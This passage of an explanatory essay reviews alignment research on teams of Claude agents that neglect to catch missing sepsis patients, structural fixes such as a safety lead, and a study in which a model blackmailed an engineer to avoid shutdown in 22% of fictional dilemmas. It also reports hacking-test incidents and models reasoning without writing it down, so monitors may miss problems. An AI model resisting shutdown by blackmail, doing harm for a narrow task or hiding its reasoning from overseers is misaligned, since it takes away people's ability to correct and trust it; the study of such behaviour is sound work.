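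Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer worked on its own part, and agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it was missing patients, or fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears, because another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, and on the news task the link was clear for only one model.

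The researchers then tried changing how the team worked. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped only with some models.

The most reliable change was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to alter any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. With every model, this brought teams back to the single-agent level on the sepsis task, and it worked with most models on the news task. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect. Naming a lead without the document often worked, but less consistently.

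This closely resembles the human cases. The English nurse who could interrupt a consultant and the Idaho safety officer whom managers promoted to foreman rank also had a specific duty and the power to carry it out. The requirement to report concerns is closer to American quarry training, which teaches miners to report hazards but leaves someone else to decide whether to fix them. But by design, a team that caught more sepsis spent more money, so the safety lead shifted the balance between safety and cost.

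The experiment doesn't show that structure can replace training. Every model in it had already received alignment training, and the teams' problem was neglect; no agent was trying to cause harm. If the lead were deceptive, its authority over the whole program would make things worse. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models.

How well alignment training carries over to new situations therefore still matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. They put a model in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer about to shut it down. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

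They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. Training on examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on cases like the test did not improve results on such audits.

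Training that closely matches the test is risky for a release decision because, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They got better results by teaching reasons as well as correct actions, which gives some support to person-focused measures. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

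Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and serious misbehaviour has continued. The company attributed the hacking-test incidents of mid-2026 partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems.

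Lindsey's judgement is more recent and covers more capable models, while Kutasov and colleagues measured their effects directly. Both can be right if some kinds of training carry over much better than others and developers can't yet predict which will. The lesson for a release review is to test models in the arrangement customers will use, including teams with and without a safety lead, and to keep some of those tests out of the training material.
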